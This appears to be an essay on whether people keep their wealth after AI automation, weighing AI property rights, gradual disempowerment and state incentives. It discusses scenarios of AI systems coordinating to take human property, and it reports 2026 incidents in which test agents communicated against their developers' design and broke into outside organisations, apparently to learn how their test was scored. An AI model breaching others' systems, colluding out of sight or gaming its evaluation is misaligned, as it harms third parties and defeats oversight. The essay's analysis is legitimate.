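Suppose trade adds 2,500 to what each side gets from peace. Peace is then worth 5,500, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. If trade added less than 2,000, a surprise attack would still be worth more. Even with the gain of 2,500, an AI that expected people to attack would do better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein are more optimistic than this simple version, and argue that a long series of small, enforceable exchanges would make cooperation the better choice for both sides.

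Their argument requires people to have something to sell. They think human labour could stay valuable even if AI were better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI system can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs and $50 an hour maintaining a data centre. It gains by paying a person $30 an hour for the maintenance and spending its own time on drugs.

This works while AI labour is scarce. If developers can cheaply run another copy, a person can't charge more for maintenance than the copy would cost. In Restrepo's model, wages have the same limit.

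Trade also protects workers better than owners. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay on LessWrong, compares what a powerful AI could gain by seizing someone's property, minus the cost of seizing it, with what that person would produce if left alone. If a woman's work is worth $5,000 a year to AI systems and her land would be worth $100,000 a year to them, her work would do little to protect her. People who live off large fortunes and don't work would be in the most danger.

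### Owners who expect to become obsolete

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, offers a reason for AI to respect the property of people who do no work at all. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He would also let AI systems earn wages and own things, once they have goals that persist from one task to the next. His argument goes roughly like this:

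1. AI systems that own property need others to respect their claims.
2. Most claims are safe because everybody expects everybody else to respect them, and few owners could defend their property by force.
3. Taking everything from one group would weaken that expectation. Other owners would worry about being next, and would work and invest less.
4. After full automation people would be living off their property. But better AI would eventually make today's AI obsolete too, and it would then have to live off its own savings.
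5. AI systems that foresaw this would therefore oppose any rule that let the productive take from the unproductive.

Assadi uses Alaska to illustrate the weaker group's position. Property there, excluding federal property, is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and divide the property among themselves, and Alaska couldn't defeat them in a war. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that people in every other state would start to wonder whether they were next.

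Assadi also argues that respect for property doesn't depend on human instincts, which AI might lack. Hunter-gatherers typically had very limited property rights. A skilled hunter who refused to share his kill could expect ridicule, then exile, and sometimes murder. Large societies came to protect private property because it was useful, and he expects AI systems to find it useful for the same reasons. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could get a job, invest its wages and buy paperclips, and might prefer that to a risky revolution.

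In the podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Daniel Filan pressed Assadi on whether AI systems would see themselves as being in the same position as people. He noted that Alaskans work, so the other states would lose what Alaskans produce if they took their property. If people produced nothing, AI systems could adopt a rule of taking only from those who produce nothing, and the AI systems still working would feel safe.

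Assadi replied that the AI systems would feel safe only until a better model replaced them. He described three generations of AI, the weakest of which sees people losing everything because they are useless and knows that it will be useless one day too. Even without scientific progress, changes in fashion or in how companies work could make an old system obsolete.

Some systems might never become obsolete, perhaps because their owners keep upgrading them. Filan imagined that such systems did 60 percent of all work and lesser AI did the rest. Assadi thinks the stronger group would still hesitate to rob people, because the lesser AI might then refuse to work for the same wages. But the stronger group could seize the lesser AI's computers and run more copies of itself on them, which human conquerors can't do. Assadi answers that the lesser AI could threaten to destroy its own computers, but whether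 that would work depends on how well the computers' owners guard them.

The argument therefore works best in a world with many kinds of AI, each unsure of its future. Salib and Goldstein instead treat AI as a single player, which they think may be realistic because identical copies with identical goals would act together. If AI did act as one, trade might still protect people whose work it wanted, but there would be no other AIs with property to be alarmed if it robbed everyone else.

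### War communism

Assadi's main historical evidence comes from Russia. Under war communism, from 1918 to 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, took grain from peasants and banned most private trade. According to Trotsky, Lenin had predicted that socialism would make Russia the greatest state in the world within six months. Assadi told Filan that industrial output instead fell by 80 percent, the grain harvest by 40 percent and urban wages by about two thirds.

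The first two figures are close to those of economic historians. Alec Nove's *An Economic History of the USSR* gives a fall of 79 percent in the output of large-scale industry between 1913 and 1921, and 69 percent for industry as a whole. So Assadi's 80 percent is right for large factories but too high if it includes small workshops. Farm output fell by 40 percent.

These comparisons start in 1913, before the First World War, and end after a civil war, so they can't show how much of the damage came from abolishing property. Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison (2011), in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, found that Russia's economy did somewhat better during the world war than historians had thought, and worse during the civil war. More of the collapse therefore happened under the Bolsheviks, but fighting, blockade and broken railways also did harm in those years. Output recovered after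 Lenin let peasants sell their surplus again from 1921, but by then the civil war was nearly over.

The policy still very likely did serious damage, because peasants who expected soldiers to take their grain had little reason to plant more than they could eat. But that is an argument against robbing people who produce things. Robbing people who only collect rent doesn't directly discourage production, and Assadi's argument works only if it is nearly as harmful.

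History supports his argument less there. Japan's landlords received very little for their farms after the Second World War, yet the country's economy then grew faster than nearly any other for two decades. American investors didn't conclude from the abolition of slavery that they would lose their factories next. In both countries it was clear who would lose property and why, so other owners could tell that they weren't among them.

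### What the owners of AI would give up

Giving AI systems property rights would take property from their owners. If an AI could keep its wages and refuse to work, its developer's shareholders would no longer own the company's most valuable product. Assadi compares this to the end of slavery, when slaveholders lost their slaves but kept everything else they owned. Under his proposal, people could still own land, chips, data companies and AI companies, but the AI companies might be worth much less.

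It is also unclear why anyone would pay to build an AI that could leave. Filan has suggested the idea amounts to a hidden ban on building advanced AI. Assadi thinks developers would try to train systems that wanted to pay them back, which would give developers a commercial reason to solve AI misalignment. As a compromise, the law could give the developer part of each system's wages.

Filan found the first of these suggestions hard to reconcile with the rest of the proposal. If a developer can train AI to hand over its wages, it can presumably also train AI to leave people's property alone, which would make the new rights unnecessary. Assadi answered that the first systems may be easy to train, but that their values could drift over many generations. Property rights would already be in place by the time training stopped working. The developer would bear a definite cost to protect against a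 danger that might never arise, so shareholders would probably resist the change.

### One system that needs nobody

If a single AI became more powerful than everyone else combined, it could take human property without fearing that others would follow its example and take its own. It could make what it needed without trade and put down any resistance. Assadi accepts that property rights would do little to protect people in this case. He thinks this case is unlikely because it would probably require AI to improve its own software very quickly on a fixed supply of chips.

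Such an explosion requires each doubling of total research effort to more than double software efficiency. Assadi estimates from noisy evidence that the odds are about even that this has been true of AI in recent years. But developers' supplies of chips and data grew in those years and wouldn't during an explosion, so he puts the chance of one at 5 to 10 percent.

Assadi's essay dates from around the beginning of 2026. Two METR researchers later examined the question and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, so the estimate of 5 to 10 percent may be too confident. Assadi expects AI to enter the economy gradually because it is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. AI systems would then own property under human law for years before they could do without people. Acceleration would shorten that period even if it didn't produce a single winner.

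The danger also grows before any one system has most of the power. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* points out that if three agents together are as powerful as everyone else, they can organise a takeover much more easily than millions of people could. The weak are protected when there are many strong agents who each expect the others to punish a thief. A few AI companies whose models run nearly everything might not provide this protection, even if each company ran millions of copies.

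### A line between AI and people

AI systems could also keep property law but exclude people from it. Simon Lermen, who debated Alexander about whom AI would obey, expects something like this if there are many AI systems that don't share human aims. They might recognise one another's claims because that would take fewer resources than fighting. But people would have no part in those agreements, just as dogs that mark trees have no part in human contracts.

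Assadi replies that people don't trade with animals mainly because animals can't understand an offer, whereas people can. He borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, who suggested that ants could clean the insides of pipes if anyone could hire them. He also points out that Amazon doesn't rob a man who sells ice cream on the beach, though the man may understand almost nothing about how the company works.

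The ice cream seller, however, lives in a state that Amazon doesn't control, so he could call the police if Amazon took his cart. He would be a better comparison for people under AI if Amazon also ran the police, the courts and the army.

Filan raised the harder case of pigs, which plainly don't want to die, yet people kill them without worrying that this will encourage future AI to kill people. Assadi answered that pigs don't respect anyone else's life in return, and that most people have never thought about how future AI might treat them, whereas AI systems would certainly know that better AI was coming. But Filan noted that most people who work on the risks of AI aren't vegetarians, even though they have thought about how future AI might treat people. This is weak evidence, since few of them think their diet will influence a future AI, but it suggests that knowing about a stronger successor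 isn't enough to make anyone treat weaker beings well.

The precedent argument fails if everyone can see where the taking will stop. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* calls the boundary between people and AI a possible Schelling point, an obvious place for everyone to settle without discussing it. An AI that joined in robbing people could reasonably expect its allies to treat the robbery as a special case. It wouldn't need to trust them much, because no similarly clear line would separate one kind of AI from another.

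American history supports this worry. Settlers' claims against each other stayed reasonably secure while the United States drove out the Cherokee, and Americans built one of the world's richest economies on property law that had failed the land's earlier owners. The expulsion did harm American interests too, and Assadi argues that it was a mistake even from a selfish point of view. President Jefferson's government had encouraged the Cherokee to take up modern farming, so that they would need less land and give up the rest. President Jackson's government then broke its agreements with them, which Assadi thinks gave other peoples good reason to fight instead of negotiating.

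The best response may be to act early to keep humans and AIs from becoming two separate sides. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* suggests that people would be safer among many different kinds of robots and human-robot mixtures, all making friends and doing business with one another. Assadi thinks denying AIs any rights would deepen the division by giving every AI the same grievance against every human. He also hopes people could upgrade themselves and stay useful. These measures would make the sides harder to tell apart, but full automation would create a new division between those who work and those who only own things.

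AI systems might also be much better than people at coordinating with one another. Assadi discusses "treaty bots", AI systems that two parties build jointly to enforce an agreement between them. Filan suggests that an AI could accurately simulate a partner to see whether it would cheat. Either method could let AI systems rob people while credibly promising never to rob one another.

Assadi doubts that such tools would work perfectly. One party could hide a flaw in a treaty bot, and AI systems may not understand their own workings well enough to prove what they will do. He is probably right that some distrust would remain, but an alliance against people might not need perfect trust, since human armies have functioned with much less.

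### Smaller thefts

Even if the precedent argument is right, it is mostly a reason to expect that people wouldn't lose everything. Assadi told Filan that Jefferson's policy was economically rational, though he didn't claim it was just. He imagines it would have left peoples like the Cherokee with perhaps a tenth of their land, after a partly forced sale in exchange for ploughs and training. AI systems might similarly take most of the land and energy people own, pay something for it, and tell other owners that they had respected property rights.

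Assadi thinks people would have less to fear if AI had property rights, because AI would earn most of the world's wealth anyway and have little reason to fight for the rest. He accepts that wars and revolutions would continue and that some people would lose property in them. He estimates a 5 to 10 percent risk of human extinction or enslavement if AI gets these rights, and perhaps double that if it doesn't. Those numbers don't include partial losses, which an owner would also want to count.

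Filan worried that once one AI succeeded in taking human property, the others would have less reason to hold back. If 100 AIs decide independently and each has a 0.5 percent chance of trying, the chance that at least one will try is about 39 percent. Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning but suggested that the other AIs might stop the first thief to protect the whole system. Having many kinds of AI makes a joint decision to rob people less likely but creates more chances for one of them to start.

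### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026 AI agents entered other organisations' computers several times. The largest known case was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a hacking test. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart set up their own message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

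These agents didn't reliably stop when computers owned by other people were in the way of their task. That is good evidence against assuming that today's training already produces AI that respects property. The Hugging Face case also makes it harder to dismiss the idea that AI systems could cooperate against an owner without anyone's permission.

The incidents are much less informative about Assadi's proposal. The agents owned nothing and could expect no wages, so they had nothing to lose if property became less secure. Nobody has tested whether agents with savings would behave differently. Hundreds of agents from one company, all taking the same test, would also find it easier to cooperate than rival systems with separate wealth.

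The developers had assigned these agents to practise hacking, and there is no sign that the agents wanted to keep what they reached. A person who breaks into an office to copy an exam hasn't shown that she would seize the building. The known cases also don't show how often agents break in when they can, because nobody has published how many had a similar opportunity and didn't take it.

### AI that means well

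Owners could lose their property even to AI that cared about people. Lermen sees no reason for such an AI to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took charge. Some people would be enormously rich because they had bought the right shares a few years earlier. An AI that wanted everyone to live well might see better uses for that wealth.

A more capable AI could still have reasons to respect human property. People make plans around what they own, and many would object to losing it even if they got something better in return. They also disagree about what a fair distribution would be, so an AI that respected their opinions might hesitate to impose one. Or its developers might have trained it to obey the law, as Alexander expects. These reasons apply much more strongly to a family's house and pension than to a claim to another galaxy, which nobody's existing plans depend on.

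This is the opposite of Hanson's retirement country, where the locals may not care about the retiree at all but leave her savings alone. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, argues that AI that wanted people to be happy would in principle be far better for them than AI that merely traded with them. That is surely true for most people, since they have little to trade, but a very rich person might do better under the indifferent AI if it obeyed the law.

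## Could people lose their wealth without anyone taking it?

Hanson's retiree could keep every dollar she brought to the robots' country and still become insignificant there. If the locals' wealth grew faster than hers, they would eventually outbid her for anything scarce, without breaking a law or wishing her harm. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that the same would probably happen to humanity as a whole, even if people owned all the capital at first and everything afterwards was peaceful.

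### Getting richer and owning less

Suppose people own 90 percent of all wealth and AI systems own the rest. Human wealth grows 20 percent a year, and AI wealth grows 30 percent.

| Years | Human wealth | AI wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 10 | 557 | 138 | 80% |
| 30 | 21,364 | 26,200 | 45% |
| 60 | 5.1 million | 69 million | 7% |

People are 237 times as rich after 30 years and more than 56,000 times as rich after 60, but their share has collapsed. After n years:

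Human wealth ÷ AI wealth = 9 × (1.2 ÷ 1.3)ⁿ

If AI wealth grows 30 percent a year, the ratio of human wealth to AI wealth halves about every nine years. If AI wealth grew 21 percent a year, the human share would take about 265 years to fall to half of all wealth, so a small gap in growth rates would hardly matter to anyone alive today.

AI systems could open a large gap just by saving more than people, even if they invested no better. Suppose everyone earns 30 percent a year, but people spend a third of that while AI systems reinvest everything. Human wealth again grows 20 percent a year. Trammell and Patel use the same reasoning about people to conclude that patient savers will end up with nearly everything, and they expect charitable trusts to be among them. Zvi finds it funny that they leave out AI systems, which could be more patient than any trust. But people would have little need to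 keep spending a third of their income after it had grown a hundredfold. If their spending rose more slowly than their wealth, this kind of gap would shrink by itself.

### Buying into the new economy

Millidge's main evidence is the decline of Europe's landed aristocracy, which lost its dominance even in countries such as Britain, where nobody confiscated its estates. Landowners could afford the large investments that factories, canals and railways needed. But land was no longer the most productive capital, and people who had started with a single mine or factory and reinvested the profits overtook the landowners.

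AI could likewise create kinds of capital that today's owners don't hold and wouldn't recognise in time. Investors who try to own a little of everything through an index fund would mostly own companies that are already large. Suppose a new company grows from $10 million to $10 billion before it lists on a stock exchange. A fund that buys on the first day buys at the $10 billion valuation, after the thousandfold gain has gone to the founders and their early backers. If the founders were AI systems, much of that gain would never reach a person.

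Today's leading AI developers don't fit this pattern well because they need enormous sums from outsiders, as Anthropic's share offering showed. The argument applies better to companies like the successful websites and apps Millidge mentions, whose founders kept large stakes because they needed little outside money.

Owners also have to know what their capital is worth to whoever uses it. A feudal landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could charge a tenant nearly everything beyond the tenant's upkeep. Suppose a field yields a surplus of $100 as farmland and $1,000 as the site of a factory. The landlord doesn't know how much the factory would make, and other landlords are competing with him, so he accepts a rent of $150. The industrialist keeps $850 and invests it. People who owned chips and land might likewise charge AI systems too little if the systems had found better uses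 for those assets.

Millidge calls this value leakage and thinks even a small leak would eventually reduce people's share to almost nothing. If 1 percent of their share passes to AI systems in each round of growth, and the systems keep and invest it, the human share shrinks geometrically, halving after 69 rounds. Millidge expects a much faster decline because he thinks existing owners probably capture less than half the value in each round. He gives no data for this estimate, which would leave them with about 3 percent after five rounds. Some readers of his essay objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that people notice the royal families that survived and forget the ones that didn't.

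### Signing what the adviser proposes

In a very fast economy, an owner would probably have to leave most decisions to an AI adviser. She might be asked to approve proposals whose explanations she couldn't check. If her wealth grew 20 percent a year, it would double in less than four years, and she would have no obvious reason to complain. To find out that 30 percent had been possible, she would need a second adviser that was at least as capable as the first and not cooperating with it.

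Company managers already know far more about the business than shareholders do. Shareholders spread their attention over many investments and usually step in only to prevent the worst abuses. Millidge expects AI managers to be faster, better informed and better at coordinating with one another. He thinks people could therefore lose practical control long before they lost majority ownership.

Contracts can also move wealth to the better informed side, even when every price looks fair. Suppose a woman owns 100 mining claims. Half are worth $50 each and half are worth $150, but she can't tell which is which. An AI buyer can, and it offers her the average value, $100, for any claim it picks. It buys the 50 good ones for $5,000 and leaves her with 50 bad ones worth $2,500. Her wealth has fallen from $10,000 to $7,500. The buyer didn't lie, so a court would probably uphold the sales. She could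 have insisted on selling all 100 claims together or not at all, but someone who avoids trading with better informed buyers will also struggle to move into new kinds of capital.

Jan Kulveit, who studies AI risk at Charles University in Prague, compares people in this position to five-year-olds dealing with adults. In *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), he points out that parents know more than their child and can also change what she wants, often just by explaining consequences or showing her something new. An AI adviser might similarly change what an owner wanted, so that she sincerely approved of a bargain she would once have refused. The law protects children from some kinds of influence, and Kulveit suggests that adults might need similar protection. That protection would take away some of their freedom to make their own bargains, which most economic arguments about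 markets take for granted.

### Land, energy and taxes

A tiny share of an enormous economy may be enough for a comfortable life, but it is less reassuring for someone who depends on things whose supply hardly grows, such as land. In the example above, total wealth grows 476-fold in 30 years and human wealth only 237-fold. If the price of land rose in step with total wealth, human wealth would then buy half as much land as at the start, and about a thirteenth as much after 60 years. People without land could find housing and food harder to afford, even while films, medical advice and legal help became almost free.

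Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry that AI systems could outbid people in this way for land, energy and raw materials, and that producers might stop making some things people need because supplying AI paid better. They cite a 2018 paper in which Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered whether rapidly multiplying AI could make basic necessities unaffordable.

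Natural resources still account for only a small part of world income, so it could be a long time before scarcity has a serious effect. Millidge leaves open whether AI systems would find it easier to look for resources elsewhere than to price people out of them.

Owning land protects a family from rising rents but not from a tax on what the land could earn. Suppose a family lives on a plot that would rent for $2,000 a year, and the government taxes it at 80 percent of that, or $1,600. If data centre operators become willing to pay $200,000 a year for such sites, the tax rises to $160,000, though the family earns no more from its home. The family can sell shares it owns to pay the bill for a while, but eventually it may have to sell the plot, even though the government has treated it like every other landowner. By the same logic, a tax on all matter, absurd as it sounds, would charge people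 for the materials in their houses because a factory could make better use of them.

How a land tax would affect people depends on who gets the revenue. If AI companies used most of the valuable land and the government shared the revenue equally among citizens, an average family would get back more than it paid. If the government instead spent the money on power lines for data centres, the tax would gradually push people off their land.

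### One process or several?

Kulveit and colleagues see all these losses as part of a single process, which they call gradual disempowerment. They argue that the economy serves people fairly well today because people do most of the work and most of the buying. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. If companies that let AI make their decisions outcompeted companies that waited for human approval, people would lose influence without any AI planning it. The economy as a whole could drift away from what people wanted even if each AI system did what its owner asked.

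Disempowerment can be relative, where people stay rich but direct less and less of the economy, or absolute, where they struggle to meet basic needs. Millidge mainly expects the relative kind. He thinks people may live far better than they do now, just as a minor rich person with a country house and modern medicine probably lives better than a powerful lord did centuries ago. Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic, because people who had lost their influence couldn't correct things if they started to go badly. They think the process could plausibly end in human extinction.

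*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. Developers do sometimes stop, as they did in 2026, but so far only for short periods. A longer halt would help only if it came before people had handed over most decisions to AI.

In a reply to Trammell and Patel, Kulveit accepted their economics but had almost no trust in it as a forecast. He cited Millidge's essay and argued that the human share of capital would more likely fall to roughly zero than end up with the heirs of today's rich. He expected people to lose their influence over the state at about the same time as they lost their wages. He also objected that economists treat people's wants as fixed, although culture shapes them. If AI came to dominate culture, people might use their votes and shares to support their own decline.

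Kulveit later put the chance that Trammell's central assumptions hold at about 1 percent. He argues more generally that an economic argument can be valid and still useless as a forecast. If an argument needs ten assumptions and each is 60 percent likely, the chance that all ten hold is only 0.6 percent. That calculation treats the assumptions as independent, which they probably aren't. If AI systems stayed loyal to their owners, for example, people would be more likely both to keep their capital and to make sensible decisions about it. Trammell and Patel also said they were only exploring what follows from one model of inequality. But Kulveit is right that any such model needs an assumption about whether AI systems can own capital, because that assumption could reverse its conclusion.

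### Could people keep their share?

*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog, summarises Laine's case for the opposite forecast. Everyone would have about equally good AI investment advisers, so they would all earn the same return and keep their current share of wealth indefinitely. Laine has since added a note to *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* saying that inequality between people wasn't his main concern. Trammell and Patel make a similar assumption, though they allow that a bigger budget may buy better advice and that some investors may profit early on from private knowledge. The human share of wealth would hold steady only if people did as well as any AI systems that invested for themselves.

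Index funds could give people the average return on everything if new companies listed early, sold their shares at a fair price and passed their profits on to shareholders. Companies would have less reason to list if ordinary investors had little money to offer them. Trammell and Patel suggest making it harder for companies to stay private, or letting banks invest small savers' deposits more freely. They also mention the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2025 proposal to merge the leading AI projects into a few publicly traded companies that governments would regulate like utilities. An index fund could then own much of the most important new capital, at least until AI systems started their own companies.

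One reader of Millidge's essay pointed out that loyal AI advisers would undermine the comparison with the aristocracy. If landowners had held 80 percent of the capital in 1800, and 80 percent of all industrialists and workers had devoted themselves to making landowners richer, the landowners would probably have kept that share.

This only works if loyal AI is about as good at making money as any other kind. If using loyal AI made people's wealth grow one percentage point a year more slowly, their share would shrink as slowly as in the 265-year example, but with a gap of ten points they would lose their majority within 30 years. The adviser would also have to be loyal to its client and not to the company that trained it. A client could pay a rival company's AI to check the advice, which would help as long as the two systems didn't make the same mistakes or gain from the same bad deal.

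A trust can stop its beneficiaries from spending a fortune or signing it away. Trammell and Patel expect families to use trusts more, and expect foundations that spend slowly to receive a growing share of income. American foundations generally have to pay out 5 percent of their assets each year, but this would hardly slow their growth if interest rates were many times higher. But rules that prevent bad bargains can also prevent good ones. A trust set up in 1800 that could hold only farmland would have been hard to defraud, but it could not have invested in railways. If the trust instead gives an AI trustee wide discretion, the family again depends on the trustee's loyalty.

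Governments could also limit what AI systems may own. Kulveit and colleagues suggest this, along with taxes on AI-generated revenue and mandatory human oversight of critical decisions. Zvi thinks AI systems that couldn't own anything would find it very difficult to do business. AI systems could also get around a ban on ownership. One might run a company for a human owner who signed whatever it proposed, and the company might reinvest its profits forever. People would officially own all the wealth but control very little of it. Regulators would have to watch who makes decisions as well as who holds legal title. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much AI systems spend without supervision and what fraction of major corporate decisions they make.

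Restrictions like these cost money, so companies would have a reason to evade them, and countries without them might grow faster. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think the restrictions would mostly be stopgaps and would need international cooperation. Millidge wants to prevent anyone from creating AI that can copy itself, trade and support itself. He sees little commercial reason to build such AI, because customers want AI that does what they ask. One of his readers disagreed, arguing that an employee who can work towards a goal for years is worth more than one who can't.

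Limits on AI ownership also conflict with Assadi's plan to give AI systems property so that they have a reason to respect everyone else's. His plan might make theft less likely, but it would also let the human share of wealth start to shrink. One compromise is to let AI systems own property and tax their wealth. In the example at the start of this section, an annual tax of about 8 percent on AI wealth would keep the human share at 90 percent, and a slightly lower rate would be enough if the government gave the proceeds to people. But the government would have to be willing to collect the tax, and able to collect it from AI systems that understood the tax code better than its officials did.

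## Would governments still protect private wealth?

A government strong enough to tax AI systems would also be strong enough to take what people own, or to neglect the courts that protect it. If AI systems do what their owners want and people still run the state, whether a family keeps its savings depends on what the people in government want from that family once nobody's work matters.

### States that don't need their people

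Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and big companies look after ordinary people mainly because they gain from it. People produce goods and pay taxes, and they can remove rulers by voting or revolting. A government that taxes wages and businesses gets richer when its people are educated and their property is safe, so it pays for schools, roads and courts. If AI did the work, the government could collect its taxes from a few AI companies and would have much less reason to pay for schools, roads and courts.

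The name "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average developed country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

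They expect AI to be worse than oil. An oil state still needs some workers, soldiers and officials, and AI could replace all of them. Oil also runs out, which gives the state's rulers a reason to develop other industries and their people's skills.

The argument is mostly about workers, but small savers depend on the same courts. Automation also weakens the protection that rich owners might expect from a government that wants their investment. A government that seizes a factory today may lose the managers and engineers who know how to run it, but an automated factory would keep running for whoever held the passwords.

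### Why democracy might depend on work

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed an influential theory of why elites give people the vote. When crowds threaten a revolution, rulers can promise to share some wealth, but they can break the promise once the crowds go home. Suppose people can seriously threaten the government only one year in ten. If rulers promise $1,000 a year but pay only in those years, the promise is worth an average of $100 a year. Elections make the promise harder to break, and elites accept elections if repression would cost more than voters would take.

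In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) applies this theory to automation. Landowners who lived off rents had much to fear from voters, who could easily divide up an estate. Factories were harder to divide, and their owners gained from educated workers. Industry also brought people together in cities, where they could strike and protest. Governments needed ordinary men for their armies.

Automation could reverse these changes. Suppose an elite owns $100 billion and voters would take $30 billion of it. If keeping power by force would cost the elite $40 billion in strikes, deserting soldiers and idle factories, it loses less by allowing elections. Robots that never strike or desert might reduce that cost to $5 billion, while voters without wages might want $60 billion, and the elite would then lose less by using force.

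Garfinkel also points out that dictatorship was normal for about five thousand years and that democracy has been common for only two hundred. He estimated that if people and states still exist in a thousand years, there is about an 80% chance that a much smaller share of people will live in proper democracies than do now. One reader objected that he gave no statistics on how often trends this long reverse, and thought an estimate closer to 50% made more sense until someone had checked.

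The political scientist Carles Boix thinks industrialisation helped create mass politics, and arguably modern democracy, by changing where people lived and worked and raising their living standards. But democracy may survive without the conditions that helped it begin. It can also begin without much industry, as it did in India, which adopted universal suffrage when most of its people were farmers.

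Whether governments protect private wealth may depend as much on weapons as on work. *The Intelligence Curse* gives the example of bronze, which was so scarce that only a small chariot-riding elite could fight with it. Iron later equipped whole armies of ordinary men, and both power and wealth became more evenly spread. AI weapons could concentrate power and wealth as bronze did, or spread them as iron did. Drago and Laine are unsure whether AI weapons would make coups easier, since fewer people would have to cooperate, but software could tightly control who may give orders.

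### What oil states show

Governments with similar oil income have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each was then led by a single ruler for decades. From 1995 to 2014, both earned just over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money.

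Advocates of the comparison sometimes leave out this variation. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. The mistake doesn't undermine its conclusion that people should secure their share by law while governments still need them.

Eibl and Hertog think autocrats build welfare states when they fear a revolt, as Oman's rulers did. AI surveillance and drones could weaken that motive by making revolts much less frightening.

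Norway is the most hopeful case. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2011) describe it as the prime example of a country that combined great natural wealth with high growth and low inequality. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per citizen. But Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials and working courts long before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

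Many rich countries would therefore be in a position more like Norway's than Equatorial Guinea's when transformative AI arrives. But Norway has always needed its workers. If oil supplies 30 percent of its revenue, the remaining 70 percent comes from sources that include taxes on voters' wages.

The small Gulf monarchies are a closer test in one respect, because foreign workers do most of the work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where citizens are a small minority. The citizens receive generous benefits, while the workers have few rights, so these governments don't treat people according to how much they need their labour. But they still need their citizens' loyalty, which a ruler with a robotic army might not need.

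### The power to disrupt

Trammell and Patel think people could keep political power without being needed for production, because power can also come from being able to destroy things. AI might give more people that ability, for instance by helping them make biological weapons. Their example is a worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him $100,000 a year. They don't want anyone to be able to bring down the world, but they hope societies can deliberately give people enough power to demand a say in the law. They compare this to how people who stopped doing physical work could still keep fit by going to the gym.

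In his reply to Trammell and Patel, Kulveit objects that a virus kills people but does not damage data centres, so the more a state depends on machines, the less such a threat would deter it. If the threat did work, the state would have a strong reason to reduce the danger from a large free population, either by watching people more closely or by protecting a smaller number of them in places it controlled. Human control of the state also depends on people serving as its soldiers, police and officials, and machines could replace them too.

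His objection is strong against weapons that kill people but weaker against a power to stop machines. Trammell and Ho propose kill switches that would let citizens shut down the equipment they own, and compare them to the power to strike. Most strikes hurt the employer without killing anyone, and they work only if many people join in, so one angry person can't use them to coerce everyone else. But a government that wanted to take this power away from its citizens could remove the switches one district at a time. People would have to install the switches while they still had other ways to resist.

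### Do large fortunes face different risks from small ones?

A narrow ruling group gains most by seizing large fortunes, because their owners are also the people it has most reason to fear. In November 2017 the Saudi government detained hundreds of princes, officials and businessmen, many of them in a luxury hotel in Riyadh, and accused them of corruption. It later announced that settlements had brought in more than $100 billion. Ordinary Saudis kept their bank accounts. Past dictators who broke up large estates also often targeted rivals.

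A small saver is more likely to suffer from neglect. Her government might let inflation erode her savings, or its judges might refuse to hear her case if a well-connected company cheated her. She couldn't do much about either, while a billionaire might hire guards, move abroad or make friends with the new rulers.

Under majority rule, big owners face heavy taxes and small owners may come out ahead, so for most families losing the vote is a greater danger than high taxes. Suppose one household in a town of a hundred owns $50 million and the other 99 own $500,000 each. The town taxes all wealth at 10 percent and divides the money equally. Each small household pays $50,000 and gets back $99,500, while the rich one pays $5 million.

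Trammell and Patel expect democracies to find redistribution easier after full automation. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn to encourage them to work hard and start companies, and that reason would disappear. Many people also see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages, so they might support taking much of it without wanting to weaken other rights.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine expect less redistribution because countries competing to build AI will court people with capital instead of taxing them. The best outcome they foresee is a richer, more unequal version of Norway, where everyone lives well but nobody can rise by their own efforts. Both forecasts are plausible, and which is right depends a lot on how easily owners can move their capital.

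### Taxing wealth when nobody works

If wages dwindled, governments would have to tax what people own, what they earn from it, or what they spend. Suppose a woman has $1,000, which she can spend now or invest at 30 percent a year for ten years. The table compares a tax that adds 25 percent to all prices with a tax that takes half her investment returns each year. Amounts are in pre-tax prices.

| | She can buy now | She can buy in ten years | Reward for waiting |
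|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $1,000 | $13,786 | 13.8 times as much |
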